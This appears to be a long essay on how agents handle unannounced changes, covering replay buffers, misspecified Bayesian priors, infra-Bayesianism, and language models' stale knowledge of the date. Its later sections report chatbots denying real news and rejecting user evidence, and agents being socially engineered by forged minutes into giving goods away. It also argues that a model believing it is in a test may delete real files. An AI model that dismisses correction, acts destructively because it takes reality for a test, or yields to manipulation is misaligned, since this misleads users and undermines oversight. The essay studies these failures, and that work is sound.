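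Balloch (2024) argues in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* that different parts of an agent need to be trained on different records. The method trains the world model on a mixture of 80% Curious Replay and 20% random samples. It trains the value estimator on sequences where its estimates were far off, and the policy on sequences where those estimates were nearly right. When Balloch shortened the thighs of a simulated walker, the agent adapted about 1.5 times as fast as with random sampling. This was no faster than with Curious Replay alone, but the results varied less between runs.

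Balloch also built a world model out of explicit rules, such as "the yellow key opens the door". An agent using it can correct one rule after a single observation without changing the others. In a grid where lava became harmless, this agent found the new shortcut and DreamerV2 never did. But when a different key began to open the door, DreamerV2 adapted first. Correcting a rule after one observation suits a world where actions nearly always have the same effect, which isn't true of the mail robot's world.

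### Worlds that change back

The bottom row of the motor-strength table shows the danger of permanently deleting records. One agent kept only its latest 10,000 records, which covered about 20,000 frames of walking. By the time the motors regained their full strength, it had deleted nearly all its records of walking with strong motors. It scored 290, against 481 for the agent that kept its whole buffer. Age was also a poor guide to which records were stale. After a permanent change, every stale record is older than every fresh one, but when the strength alternated, a randomly chosen stale record was older than a randomly chosen fresh one only 54% of the time.

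Keeping everything in one buffer is still a poor solution because the agent trains a single model on two sets of records that contradict each other. The agent of Alegre and colleagues avoids this by storing a separate model for each world it meets. If a caretaker mends the mail robot's door, a robot that has stored its old estimate of 0.9 can recognize the old condition in about eight tries, whereas relearning the figure with a standard error of 0.03 takes about 100.

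Yang's experiment does not fairly test this approach. Its restarted model imitates how such an agent handles a new world, but neither gravity nor motor strength ever returned to normal, so a stored model could not have helped. Yang lists a comparison with a full library of models as future work.

A library takes up memory, and a stored model helps only if the world returns to nearly the same condition. If a mended hinge gives the door a 0.8 chance of opening, the stored 0.9 is a good starting point, but the robot should keep learning. The number of models can also grow quickly if each one describes the whole world. A building with ten doors, each either sound or faulty, has 1,024 possible conditions. If the robot models each door separately, as Alver and colleagues did with regions, it needs only 20 models, two for each door.

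## When the true world is not among the agent's hypotheses

A library of models covers only the conditions the robot has already met. An ideal Bayesian agent would seem to need neither a library nor an alarm. Its prior would cover every way the world could behave, including every way it could change, and it would use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs as it observed the world.

### The argument that updating is enough

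The argument has three premises:

1. Every changing world is also a fixed world with a hidden state.
2. The agent's prior gives some probability to the true fixed world.
3. An agent with such a prior needs only Bayes' rule.

The hypothesis "the door opens nine times in ten up to trip 1,000 and half the time after that" is a fixed law, even though the door changes. The run-length method also uses a fixed law, with the run length as its hidden state. When it drops old data after a few failures, it is only applying Bayes' rule.

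The most ambitious version uses a universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. This prior covers every world whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. Each hypothesis gets a weight of about 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. The agent's forecast is a weighted average over all the hypotheses, so it gives any sequence of outcomes at least 2^−K times the probability that the true hypothesis gives it. Its total loss is therefore at most K ln 2 nats (about 0.69K) higher than that of an agent that knew the truth from the start.

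A change then adds no more to the agent's loss than the bits needed to describe it. Suppose the door's chance of opening falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and describing this change takes 20 extra bits, about ten for the trip number and ten for everything else. This adds at most 14 nats to the agent's loss, however long the agent works. A forecaster that kept predicting 0.9 would lose as much within 27 trips of the change. If the change came at trip 1,000,000 instead of trip 1,000, describing it would take about ten more bits, which would raise the limit by about 7 nats.

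*On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors* supports the third premise for forecasting. If the process generating the data belongs to the model class, a statistician only has to find the right prior, however large the class is. The paper also shows that for any predictor, some Bayesian predictor does as well, apart from an extra loss that grows only with the logarithm of the number of observations.

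### What the premises leave out

A hidden state can describe any change, but it doesn't help an agent foresee one. Suppose one hypothesis keeps the door's chance at 0.9 forever and another lowers it to 0.5 after trip 1,000. They make identical predictions for the first 1,000 trips, so until then the agent can only use its prior to choose between them. If the door's chance took an unrelated new value on every trip, a fixed law could still describe it, but the description would get longer with every trip, and past trips wouldn't help the agent predict later ones.

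The premise that the prior includes the true world is much more doubtful. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, explained why in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. An agent must compute with all its hypotheses, so each must be simpler to compute than the agent itself. But the real world contains the agent, and perhaps other agents at least as complex, so no hypothesis can describe that world in full. Kosoy says Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief" that the world has low computational complexity, because they assign this false statement a probability of 1.

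This objection also applies to the universal prior. It covers every computable world, but no computer can calculate its forecasts exactly. Any program that does produce forecasts will predict badly in some computable world, because a slightly longer program could run a copy of it and always produce the outcome it forecasts as less likely.

An agent can keep making bad choices indefinitely when its hypotheses exclude the true world. Suppose a prankster jams the door whenever the mail robot chooses it and frees it whenever the robot takes the corridor, from which the robot can see the door. The robot's hypotheses include only doors that ignore its choices. Its estimate of the probability that the door is open falls to 0.6, where the two routes have the same expected time. The estimate then hovers there, because the robot tries the door and finds it stuck whenever the estimate is higher, and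 takes the corridor and sees the door open whenever it is lower. The robot tries the door on 40% of trips and averages 52 seconds per trip, compared with 40 if it always took the corridor.

A designer could add this particular prankster to the robot's hypotheses. Most hinges don't respond to a robot's plans, and a rough model of a hinge may be good enough. Kosoy's argument shows that an agent's hypotheses are incomplete, but not how much harm this will do.

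Updating may not be enough even when the prior includes the truth. The standard convergence theorem covers only predictions about what the agent will see if it follows its current policy, so it does not help an agent whose prior leads it never to test the door.

### Confidence in the wrong model

A prior or model class is misspecified if it leaves out the true world. This can be harmless. Suppose an agent assumes that a coin has some fixed chance of landing heads and starts with a uniform prior over that chance. After h heads in n flips, it gives heads on the next flip a probability of (h + 1) / (n + 2), a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession. If the coin actually alternates between heads and tails, this probability converges to one half, which is the correct overall frequency, although the agent never learns the pattern.

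Now suppose the coin produces 1 head, then 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. At the end of every block, about two thirds of all flips so far have had the same outcome as the flips in that block. The rule therefore gives a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome that will not occur in the next block.

| Latest block | Flips so far | Probability of the same outcome again | Next block | Flips before the rule stops favouring the wrong outcome |
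|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 heads | 7 | 0.67 | 8 tails | 3 |
| 8 tails | 15 | 0.65 | 16 heads | 5 |
| 64 heads | 127 | 0.67 | 128 tails | 43 |
| 512 tails | 1,023 | 0.67 | 1,024 heads | 341 |

The errors last longer each time. Over the first 2,047 flips, the rule favours the wrong outcome 682 times. An agent that always predicted a repeat of the last flip would be wrong ten times. An agent with a constant learning rate of 0.02 would be wrong for about the first 35 flips of each long block, however long the block was. The Bayesian agent does worse because it gives old flips full weight, which would be right if the coin's bias were fixed.

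As data accumulate, a misspecified posterior usually concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth, as the statistician Robert Berk described in 1966. The closest hypotheses are those with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence of the true probabilities from the model's. If one hypothesis is closest, the agent becomes ever more certain of it, even though it is false.

Berk proved this for independent observations from a single distribution, and later work extended it to processes that are stable in the long run. One example is the door whose chance of opening switches every few months between 0.9 and 0.1. If a robot sees this door on every trip but considers only fixed chances, its posterior concentrates on 0.5, a chance the door has never had. After 10,000 trips, the posterior's standard deviation is 0.005. The robot therefore always takes the corridor, which takes 40 seconds a trip,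 while a robot that knew which phase the door was in would average 32.5 seconds.

The growing blocks of heads and tails have no stable long-run frequency, so Berk's result does not apply and the estimate swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. Kosoy notes that guarantees for misspecified priors often assume an ergodic world, roughly one that settles into a stationary distribution, and considers this assumption unrealistic.

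### Whether a Bayesian can doubt its own learning

Given these failures, an agent might reasonably allow some chance that it will never learn the truth. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, argues that the rules of Bayesian reasoning forbid this modesty. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.)

The argument concerns an agent that sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and wants to know whether some hypothesis H about the whole sequence is true. A standard theorem states that

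P(the agent's probability for H converges to 1 if H is true and to 0 if H is false) = 1

Here P is the agent's own prior, so the agent is certain in advance that it will converge to the truth.

Belot imagines recording, second by second, which of two points on Saturn's moon Hyperion is closer to the planet, and asks whether the record is periodic. No finite stretch of the record can settle this. Belot calls a prior open-minded if, whatever the agent has seen, some further data would raise the probability of "periodic" to at least one half and other data would lower it below one half. Every open-minded prior fails on some sequences. One such sequence alternates forever between data that raise the probability to at least one half and data that lower it below one half, so the agent never settles on an answer.

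Sequences that make the agent fail are, in one sense, typical. Suppose two players take turns adding blocks of digits of any length to a sequence. Whatever the first player does, the second can make the agent change its mind twice more on each turn, and so force it to fail. Yet a Bayesian agent must give failure a probability of zero. Belot objects to this certainty but doesn't blame the agent for failing, since other methods have the same trouble with this problem.

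Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues replied in 2018 that Belot's standard of modesty has unacceptable consequences. They took his argument to require that an agent never assign probability 1 to a set that is atypical in this sense. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, agree that this requirement is far too strong. It would forbid an agent to treat a coin as fair, because the sequences with half heads in the long run form an atypical set. But Nielsen and Stewart argue that Belot needs only the weaker premise that modesty is sometimes permissible.

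Simon Huttegger replied in 2015 by changing the framework. Zaffora Blando explains in *Pride and Probability* that Huttegger avoids distinguishing between events when only infinitely many observations could reveal the difference, which is a sensible restriction for a robot that will make a finite number of trips. Zaffora Blando keeps the standard framework and shows that convergence is typical for several classes of simpler questions, though every sufficiently complex class includes some questions for which convergence is not typical.

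Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, accepts that modesty should be permissible and instead gives up countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an endless list of mutually exclusive events happens equals the sum of their separate probabilities. This rule excludes a fair lottery over all the whole numbers, because the numbers' equal probabilities would have to sum to one, but they sum to infinity if they are positive and to zero if they are zero. An agent that drops the rule can give each number a probability of zero and still be certain that one of them will win. Elga shows that such an agent can also doubt that it will converge to the truth.

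This kind of humility can do the mail robot more harm than good. Suppose the robot gives a probability of one half to each of two hypotheses:

- The door has always opened half the time and always will.
- The door opens nine times in ten until a trip chosen by such a lottery, and half the time from then on.

The door then works well for 1,000 trips before its chance of opening falls to 0.5. The robot gave zero probability to a change by trip 1,000, or by any other particular trip, so under the second hypothesis it always expects the chance of opening to still be 0.9. About 720 trips after the change, the first hypothesis becomes more probable than the second, and the robot grows increasingly certain that the door never changed. The robot is humble in Elga's sense, because it gave a probability of one half in advance to being misled, but that humility can't help it recognize the change.

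In their rejoinder, *Deceptive Credences* (2021), Gong, Kadane and colleagues call an agent's probabilities deceptive if the agent approaches certainty in a false hypothesis, because it cannot tell this from becoming certain of a true one.

The dispute has limited consequences for a changing world. An agent can be certain about the infinite long run and still doubt its present estimate. After two failures, the run-length robot assigns a 28% probability to a recent change without breaking any rule Belot discusses. Belot's agents can also fail with priors that cover every sequence, including the true one, even though the data eventually rule out each false sequence.

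An agent's certainty that it will learn the truth comes from its own prior, and Zaffora Blando stresses that nothing outside the prior guarantees that it will. A robot that considers only fixed chances is as sure of learning the truth as one that allows the chances to change, so its certainty is not evidence that its hypotheses are adequate.

Belot also describes a Bayesian who forecasts snow each day. The forecaster is certain that, in the long run, the average forecast will match the frequency of snow, both on days when snow seems likely and on days when it doesn't. Yet for typical sequences of weather the two don't match, an outcome the forecaster had given a probability of zero. Anyone who kept a tally of snowy days could notice the mismatch.

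### Checking the model against the data

Bayes' rule compares hypotheses only with one another. Their probabilities always add up to 1, so one hypothesis can approach certainty just by predicting less badly than the rest. In 1980 the statistician George Box argued that scientists need two kinds of reasoning, one to estimate quantities within a model and another to criticize the model itself. Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi developed this view in *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics* (2013). They regard model checking as essential to Bayesian data analysis but separate from Bayesian updating.

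An agent can check its model by fitting it, using the fitted model to simulate many sets of data, and asking whether some feature of the real data would be unusual among the simulated ones. This common check does not require a better model for comparison.

Suppose the robot checks its fixed-chance model of the door that switches between 0.9 and 0.1. In 1,000 trips, the model predicts about 500 on which the door's outcome differs from the previous one, with a standard deviation of 16. The real door produces only about 180, because its outcomes come in streaks. The model fails the check by 20 standard deviations, even though its posterior has steadily narrowed.

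The result depends on which feature the robot checks. A check of the overall success rate over several years would find nothing wrong. Someone has to think of counting streaks, just as someone would have to think of putting a switching door in the prior. But counting streaks requires less foresight, since streaks could also reveal a sticky latch or a door that jams in wet weather.

An agent that runs many checks will get some false alarms, so it needs a threshold, as with CUSUM. A failed check also doesn't show what to believe instead. With enough data, almost any simple model will fail some check, often in ways that don't affect the agent's decisions. Gelman and Shalizi expect every model to be false and use checks to find the faults that matter.

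### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

In infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions over what the agent might observe, rather than a single distribution. So a hypothesis can describe one regularity in the world while leaving the rest open.

Kosoy's example is an infinite sequence in which every second digit is 0 and the others follow no rule the agent could compute. A Bayesian has to give definite probabilities to the other digits, and its hypotheses about them are all wrong. An infra-Bayesian can use the set of all distributions in which every second digit is 0 and assign no probabilities to the other digits (Knightian uncertainty).

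The agent values a policy by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set, as in a robust Markov decision process. It also has an ordinary prior over many such sets. Kosoy says that if the real world lies within one of them, the agent can learn this and exploit it. A robot whose hypotheses allowed the door to respond to its choices in any way could keep to the corridor, and the prankster would then do it no harm.

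Suppose the mail robot has one hypothesis in which the door's chance of opening is always at least 0.85 and another in which it is always at least 0.5. Under the first, the door takes at most 27.5 seconds on average, so the robot uses the door. The chance can drift between 0.85 and 1 without making this hypothesis false, but if it falls to 0.5, the robot needs evidence before giving the hypothesis up. With the earlier limit of one false alarm every 10,000 trips, a CUSUM test of 0.85 against 0.5 would take about 27 trips to detect the drop. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis allows for changes within its set of probabilities, but the robot still takes time to detect a change outside that set.

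Updating a set of distributions is harder than updating one. The obvious method is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution separately, but Kosoy points out that an agent that does this may abandon its own best plan. Suppose a robot is in one of two buildings, A or B, and can't assign probabilities to them. On half of all days its mail is for the west office, and it scores 1 in A and 0.5 in B, whatever it does. On the other days its mail is for the east office, and it scores 1 if it takes the right route and 0 if it takes the wrong one. The right route is through the door in A and along the corridor in B.

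| Plan for east days | Average score in A | Average score in B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Corridor | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

Before it knows the day's destination, the robot should plan to take the corridor on east days. But if it learns that the mail is for the east office and then ignores west days, either route could score 0, and it no longer has a reason to prefer the corridor.

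The infra-Bayesian update preserves the plan by remembering what the other days were worth. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe each member of the set by a distribution μ, a weight λ and an offset b. Its value is

λ × (expected reward under μ) + b

When an observation rules out some outcomes, the agent removes them from μ and adds to b what they contributed to the expected reward. In the example, b becomes 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B, so the totals match those in the table and the robot still takes the corridor. The agent then rescales the whole set. If the set contains only one distribution, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule. Under this procedure, the agent's beliefs after an observation depend on its rewards, unlike ordinary Bayesian beliefs.

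### The first working agents

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof of concept of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles only stateless problems, where the agent's actions never affect the situation it faces next. When its set contained only one distribution, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

In one test, the agent chose between two arms of a slot machine. The first paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown process could change both probabilities within these ranges before each pull. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed it an average payout of at least 0.4. It would have kept choosing that arm even if the first had paid more on every previous pull. A Bayesian agent could do worse with a bad prior, but Aryal and colleagues note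 that one with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm.

Another test included a trap. The first arm gave 1 point with a probability of 0.7, and the second with a probability of 0.3. In a safe world these were the only rewards, but in a risky world the first arm could also cause a loss of 1,000 points. The Bayesian agent assigned a prior probability to the risky world, while the infra-Bayesian agent had Knightian uncertainty about it. The table gives results for agents that always chose the action they rated best.

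| Actual chance of a risky world | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent matched a Bayesian with the right prior and did far better than one with a very bad prior. But in mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times the Bayesian's. Each pull of the worse arm in those worlds loses 0.4 points on average, so the agent must have chosen it about 99 times in a typical run.

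These results don't show how an agent performs when the true world is outside its hypotheses. Both agents in the trap test had the true world among their hypotheses, and the Bayesian agent failed because its prior gave that world too little weight. The test also didn't include a quiet change, since the payout probabilities stayed fixed during each run. Aryal and colleagues list problems with several steps, continuous states and large sets of hypotheses as future work.

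The theory's general guarantees are also weaker than they may seem, because an agent with low regret under every hypothesis can still behave foolishly in a world that none of them describes well. Suppose the robot loses 10 seconds whenever the corridor lights are off, which it can't control, and 1 second whenever it takes a pointless detour. Its policy is to take the detour on every trip until the lights fail to alternate between on and off, and never again after that. Each hypothesis gives only a range for the chance that the lights are off on any trip.

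Any hypothesis that allows the lights to alternate indefinitely must also allow them to stay off on every trip. The robot loses 10 seconds per trip if the lights stay off, but only 5, plus 1 for the detour, if they alternate. The detour therefore never affects the worst case, and the policy has low regret under every hypothesis. But if the lights actually alternate, the robot would take the detour forever.

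The designer could add the hypothesis that the lights are on every second trip. Under that hypothesis, the worst case is 5 seconds per trip without the detour and 6 with it, so the policy would no longer have low regret. The designer has to describe only part of the pattern, which is an advantage over ordinary hypotheses. But a policy could have a similar flaw for any pattern the hypotheses leave out, and nobody has shown how many patterns an agent would need to cover to behave sensibly in the real world.

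## Language models and events after their training

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn most of their facts from text that their developers collect before release. The date of the newest text is the model's training cutoff. Developers seldom retrain a model after release, so its learned knowledge stays fixed for months or years. Every event after the cutoff is a quiet change unless something in the conversation reveals it, such as a date, a document or a web search.

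The mail robot has to work out whether its door has changed. A deployed language model can be sure that time has passed and that some of its facts are out of date, but it can't tell which.

### Estimating today's date

A model could estimate the date by adding two typical gaps to its cutoff. The first is the time its developer takes after the cutoff to finish and release it. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) lists 23 models whose developers have published a cutoff. Their median gap is about seven months, with a range of one to 14 months. The second is the time since release. If people use a model evenly over the year after its release, the average conversation takes place six months after release.

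The best guess for the current date is then 13 months after the cutoff. A model with a cutoff of January 2025 should guess February 2026 and treat any date from early 2025 to early 2027 as unsurprising. If national leaders stay in office for five years on average, the hazard rate is 1/60 per month, and any given leader has a 20% chance of leaving within 13 months. A model that knows the leaders of ten countries can be 89% sure that at least one of them has left office.

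To make this estimate, a model needs its own cutoff date, which many models get wrong. Pęzik and colleagues asked each model when its training data ended. They also measured the cutoff by asking the model 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025 and using a changepoint algorithm to find where its scores dropped.

| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
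|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Of the 23 models, 17 gave an earlier cutoff date than their developer did, and the other six gave the same date. One likely reason is that people keep writing about events for years, so the final months before a cutoff are thinly covered when the developer collects the text. A model should therefore place its cutoff later than it seems. Adding 13 months to GPT-OSS-120B's own answer gives October 2022, almost three years before its release.

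A model's knowledge can also fade well before its cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 points out of 2 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later ones. It sensibly declined to answer 95% of questions about that last period. GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32% of questions about events after its measured cutoff and usually guessed.

Stale knowledge is harder to notice when a question doesn't mention a recent event. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether factory workers with a certain level of lead in their blood needed treatment or other action. The answer relied on old US standards and contained no hint that the model's knowledge might be out of date. The EU had made that level its legal limit in February 2024, after the model's measured cutoff.

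### The year a model takes it to be

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured models' sense of the date in two ways. They asked for the current year directly, and they also gave models the start of a sentence, such as "In 2019 there", and looked at which verb the model expected next. The first year for which "is" or "will" beat "was" counted as the model's current year.

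Across 13 models that had not been trained to follow instructions, the verb test gave a year that was on average 0.85 years from the training cutoff. In models that had been trained to follow instructions, both tests gave a year within one year of the cutoff. So models tend to behave as if no time has passed since their newest training text was written.

Telling a model the date only partly solves this. van Adrichem and colleagues put a year in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, and tried every year from 1900 to 2250. A small model trained on such prompts named the given year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. For Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger model, the figures were 100% and 53%. The result shows that a model can give the right date while some of its predictions still depend on the old one, though verb tense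 is a narrow test and a model that fails it might still handle recent news well.

### Two denials

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 the day before its release. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that the model insisted it was still 2024, rejected his evidence that it was 2025, and suggested that he was trying to mislead it. It had no internet connection at first. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model accepted the date and apologized once it could search the web.

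On January 3, 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, WIRED asked several chatbots why this had happened and reported their answers in *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*. Gemini 3 confirmed the attack and cited 15 sources. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first replied that this had not happened as of its training cutoff, then searched the web and gave a correct summary. ChatGPT wrote, "That didn't happen," and attributed the user's confusion to sensational headlines and misinformation. The search service Perplexity also denied the capture.

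WIRED called these answers expected behaviour, because the version of ChatGPT it used had a cutoff of September 2024. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). When its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search. Searches take time and computing power, and chatbots use automatic systems to decide which questions need a search. Perplexity's spokesperson said its system had classed the question as likely fraud and sent it to a weaker model.

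The comparison isn't perfect, since OpenAI could have adjusted its search system in those two days and there was more news to find by then. But the Tow Center is right that a cutoff can't fully explain the denial, because Claude also had an old cutoff and recovered by searching.

The question was also evidence that the event had happened. Suppose a model gives a 1% probability that the US has captured Maduro in the 15 months since its training cutoff. If people are 1,000 times as likely to ask why it happened when it has as when it hasn't, the question raises that probability to 91%. If they are only 100 times as likely, the probability rises to about 50%, which is still high enough to justify a search that takes a few seconds.

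### Where date disbelief comes from

Every language model has a training cutoff, but some accept later dates much more readily than others. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* traced much of Gemini's disbelief of such dates to supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In SFT, which follows the initial training on a huge body of text (pretraining), a model learns to imitate example answers, often written by another model. SFT was a natural place to look because the same team had found, in *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, that Gemini models behaved much the same on most safety tests after pretraining and SFT alone as after all their training.

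The team measured date disbelief with 800 prompts that asked a model to summarize documents dated 2026. Another model read each response, including the reasoning behind it, and judged whether it expressed doubt that the year was 2026.

In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned copies of a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained. Every copy was trained on the same 10,000 prompts, taken from the training data of an open model called Olmo 3, and only the answers varied. The copy trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers produced text doubting the date, but the copy trained on Olmo's original answers, which two other models had written, did not. Answers from two further models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, did not pass on the trait the way Gemini's did. The trait therefore came largely from the answers, not from the pretraining or the choice of prompts.

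When the researchers mixed Gemini's and Olmo's answers at random, disbelief rose smoothly with Gemini's share. They then tried to find the examples that had the most effect. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date. The table shows the results of treating these prompts differently from the rest.

| The 734 prompts that involved dates | The other 9,266 prompts | Did the model doubt the date? |
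|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Yes |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | No |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Yes, almost as much as with all of Gemini's answers |

About 7% of the examples were therefore enough to give the model the trait. Replacing them removed it, but deleting them hardly helped.

Google DeepMind has no settled explanation for this. The remaining Gemini answers may contain mild forms of the same doubt that a filter can't easily detect. Or the model may infer from them what kind of assistant it is supposed to be, and doubt the date because that kind of assistant would. In both cases, deleting the answers that show date disbelief leaves the model to generalize from Gemini's other answers, while replacing them gives it examples from models that treat dates normally. A developer who wants to remove date disbelief should therefore add good examples as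 well as remove bad ones.

These are preliminary results for one model and one set of prompts. Models other than Gemini may also have the problem. In a comment on Google DeepMind's post, a reader reported that in quick tests, two of Google's open Gemma models showed date disbelief, but not much more than Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B did.

### Real events taken for tests

Doubting the date in a summary does little harm, but the danger is greater when a model acts on the belief that its situation is a test or fiction. Suppose an agent could finish a task an hour sooner by deleting some files, but people would need five hours to restore them if they were real. If the agent is 90% sure the files are real, the expected loss from deleting them is 4.5 hours, so it leaves them alone. If it is 90% sure it is in a test, the expected loss is only half an hour, so it deletes them.

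Disbelief can also make a model harder to correct. Karpathy's evidence should have changed Gemini's estimate of the date, but a model that suspects a trick can treat new evidence as part of it. The mail robot could do the same if it suspected someone of faking its sensor readings. Another comment on Google DeepMind's post described an extreme case in AI Village, a public experiment with AI agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro had become convinced that an adversary was manipulating its environment, and wrote that it had "irrefutable proof".

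Google DeepMind tested only whether models expressed doubt about the date, so the link from disbelief to harmful action has so far been argued but not measured. The argument does suggest that an agent that can't tell whether its situation is real should act as if the consequences are real. This loses very little in a test, whereas treating a real situation as a test could do serious damage.

This precaution applies to the consequences of an agent's actions, not to everything people tell it, because an agent that accepted every report as real would be easy to deceive.

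### Models talked into false changes

In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops Claude, let journalists at the Wall Street Journal test an agent called Claudius, which ran a vending machine in their newsroom. The agent ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers through a chat system. The machine had no sensors to show what was happening, so Claudius relied heavily on what people told it.

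The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes how journalists misled Claudius, the AI agent running the machine. One reporter, Katherine Long, spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, after which it announced a two-hour giveaway. Another journalist made up a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, accused Claudius of breaking it, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius cut every price to zero. It ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

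Anthropic then supplied a newer model and a second agent, Seymour Cash, to act as Claudius's chief executive. Long responded with forged minutes of a meeting at which the board had supposedly suspended Seymour's authority and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius warned Seymour that the minutes appeared to be fabricated, and Seymour demanded that one of four named people confirm the meeting. This was a good check because it required evidence from someone other than Long. But after further discussion with Claudius, Seymour accepted the board's decision, and everything was free again.

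The agents had reached the right conclusion about the forgery and then abandoned it. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs suggested that the agent may have lost track of its goals as its record of instructions and conversations grew. Anthropic also said that this version had fewer safeguards than the Claude models it offers to the public.

Researchers call it a knowledge conflict when the text in a prompt contradicts what a model learned in training. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) uses a typical method to study these conflicts. A model first answers a question without added text, which shows the answer it learned. It then gets the question again with text that contradicts this answer, and researchers record which of the two answers it gives.

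Such studies have found that models sometimes trust supplied text too little and sometimes too much. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes that models often ignore supplied text that conflicts with what they learned. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes other research in which models' answers depended strongly on whether the prompt presented its evidence coherently. A forger can easily provide coherent evidence, as Long did. Earlier work reviewed in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) found that models are also influenced by how prominent the subject was in the training data and how certain the supplied text sounds.

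In the experiment that put a year in the system prompt, three of the Qwen3.5 models named that year in all 351 cases, including 1900, although no year before their training cutoff could have been right. Gemma 3 27B did so in only 30% of cases. Neither result shows good judgement, because a sensible model would accept any year from its cutoff to a few years later but need strong evidence before accepting 1900 or 2250. A developer may want a model to use an invented date, though, so naming the given year isn't always a mistake.

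### How chatbots handle current news

Recent tests show that chatbots with web access usually answer clear questions about the news correctly. In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC reports published the same day (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). The best, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 95.6%. Scores were 16 or 17 percentage points lower in a parallel test without answer choices, according to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026).

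Most errors came from searching. In 39% of the wrong answers, the chatbot failed to find relevant material, and in another 33% it relied on a source about something similar but different. When a chatbot found the right source, it almost always gave the right answer.

The researchers also changed one detail in some questions to make the premise false. Four leading chatbots had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions, but on these GPT-5 scored 19% and Grok 4, the best, scored 70%. Some models noticed the false detail but still answered incorrectly. Gemini 3 Pro pointed it out in 80% of cases but chose the right answer in only 55%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed it out in 78% and answered correctly in 46%. Grok 4 noticed only 59% of the false details, but its searches often found the correct facts anyway.

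Chatbots did better against entirely false stories in July 2026. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a test of six popular chatbots on 15 recent false stories that Russia, China and Iran or their allies had spread. NPR and the monitoring company NewsGuard asked each chatbot two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

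The two tests are hard to compare because they used different questions and were five months apart. False stories that have attracted public attention may also be easier to check than a single wrong detail. The sources a chatbot finds can mislead it. In NPR's test, Claude cited media aligned with those governments more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. Meta AI wrongly attributed one story to a French magazine and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation.

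Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that he asks chatbots to look at the evidence and sources again and then summarize them, and that the second answer is usually better.

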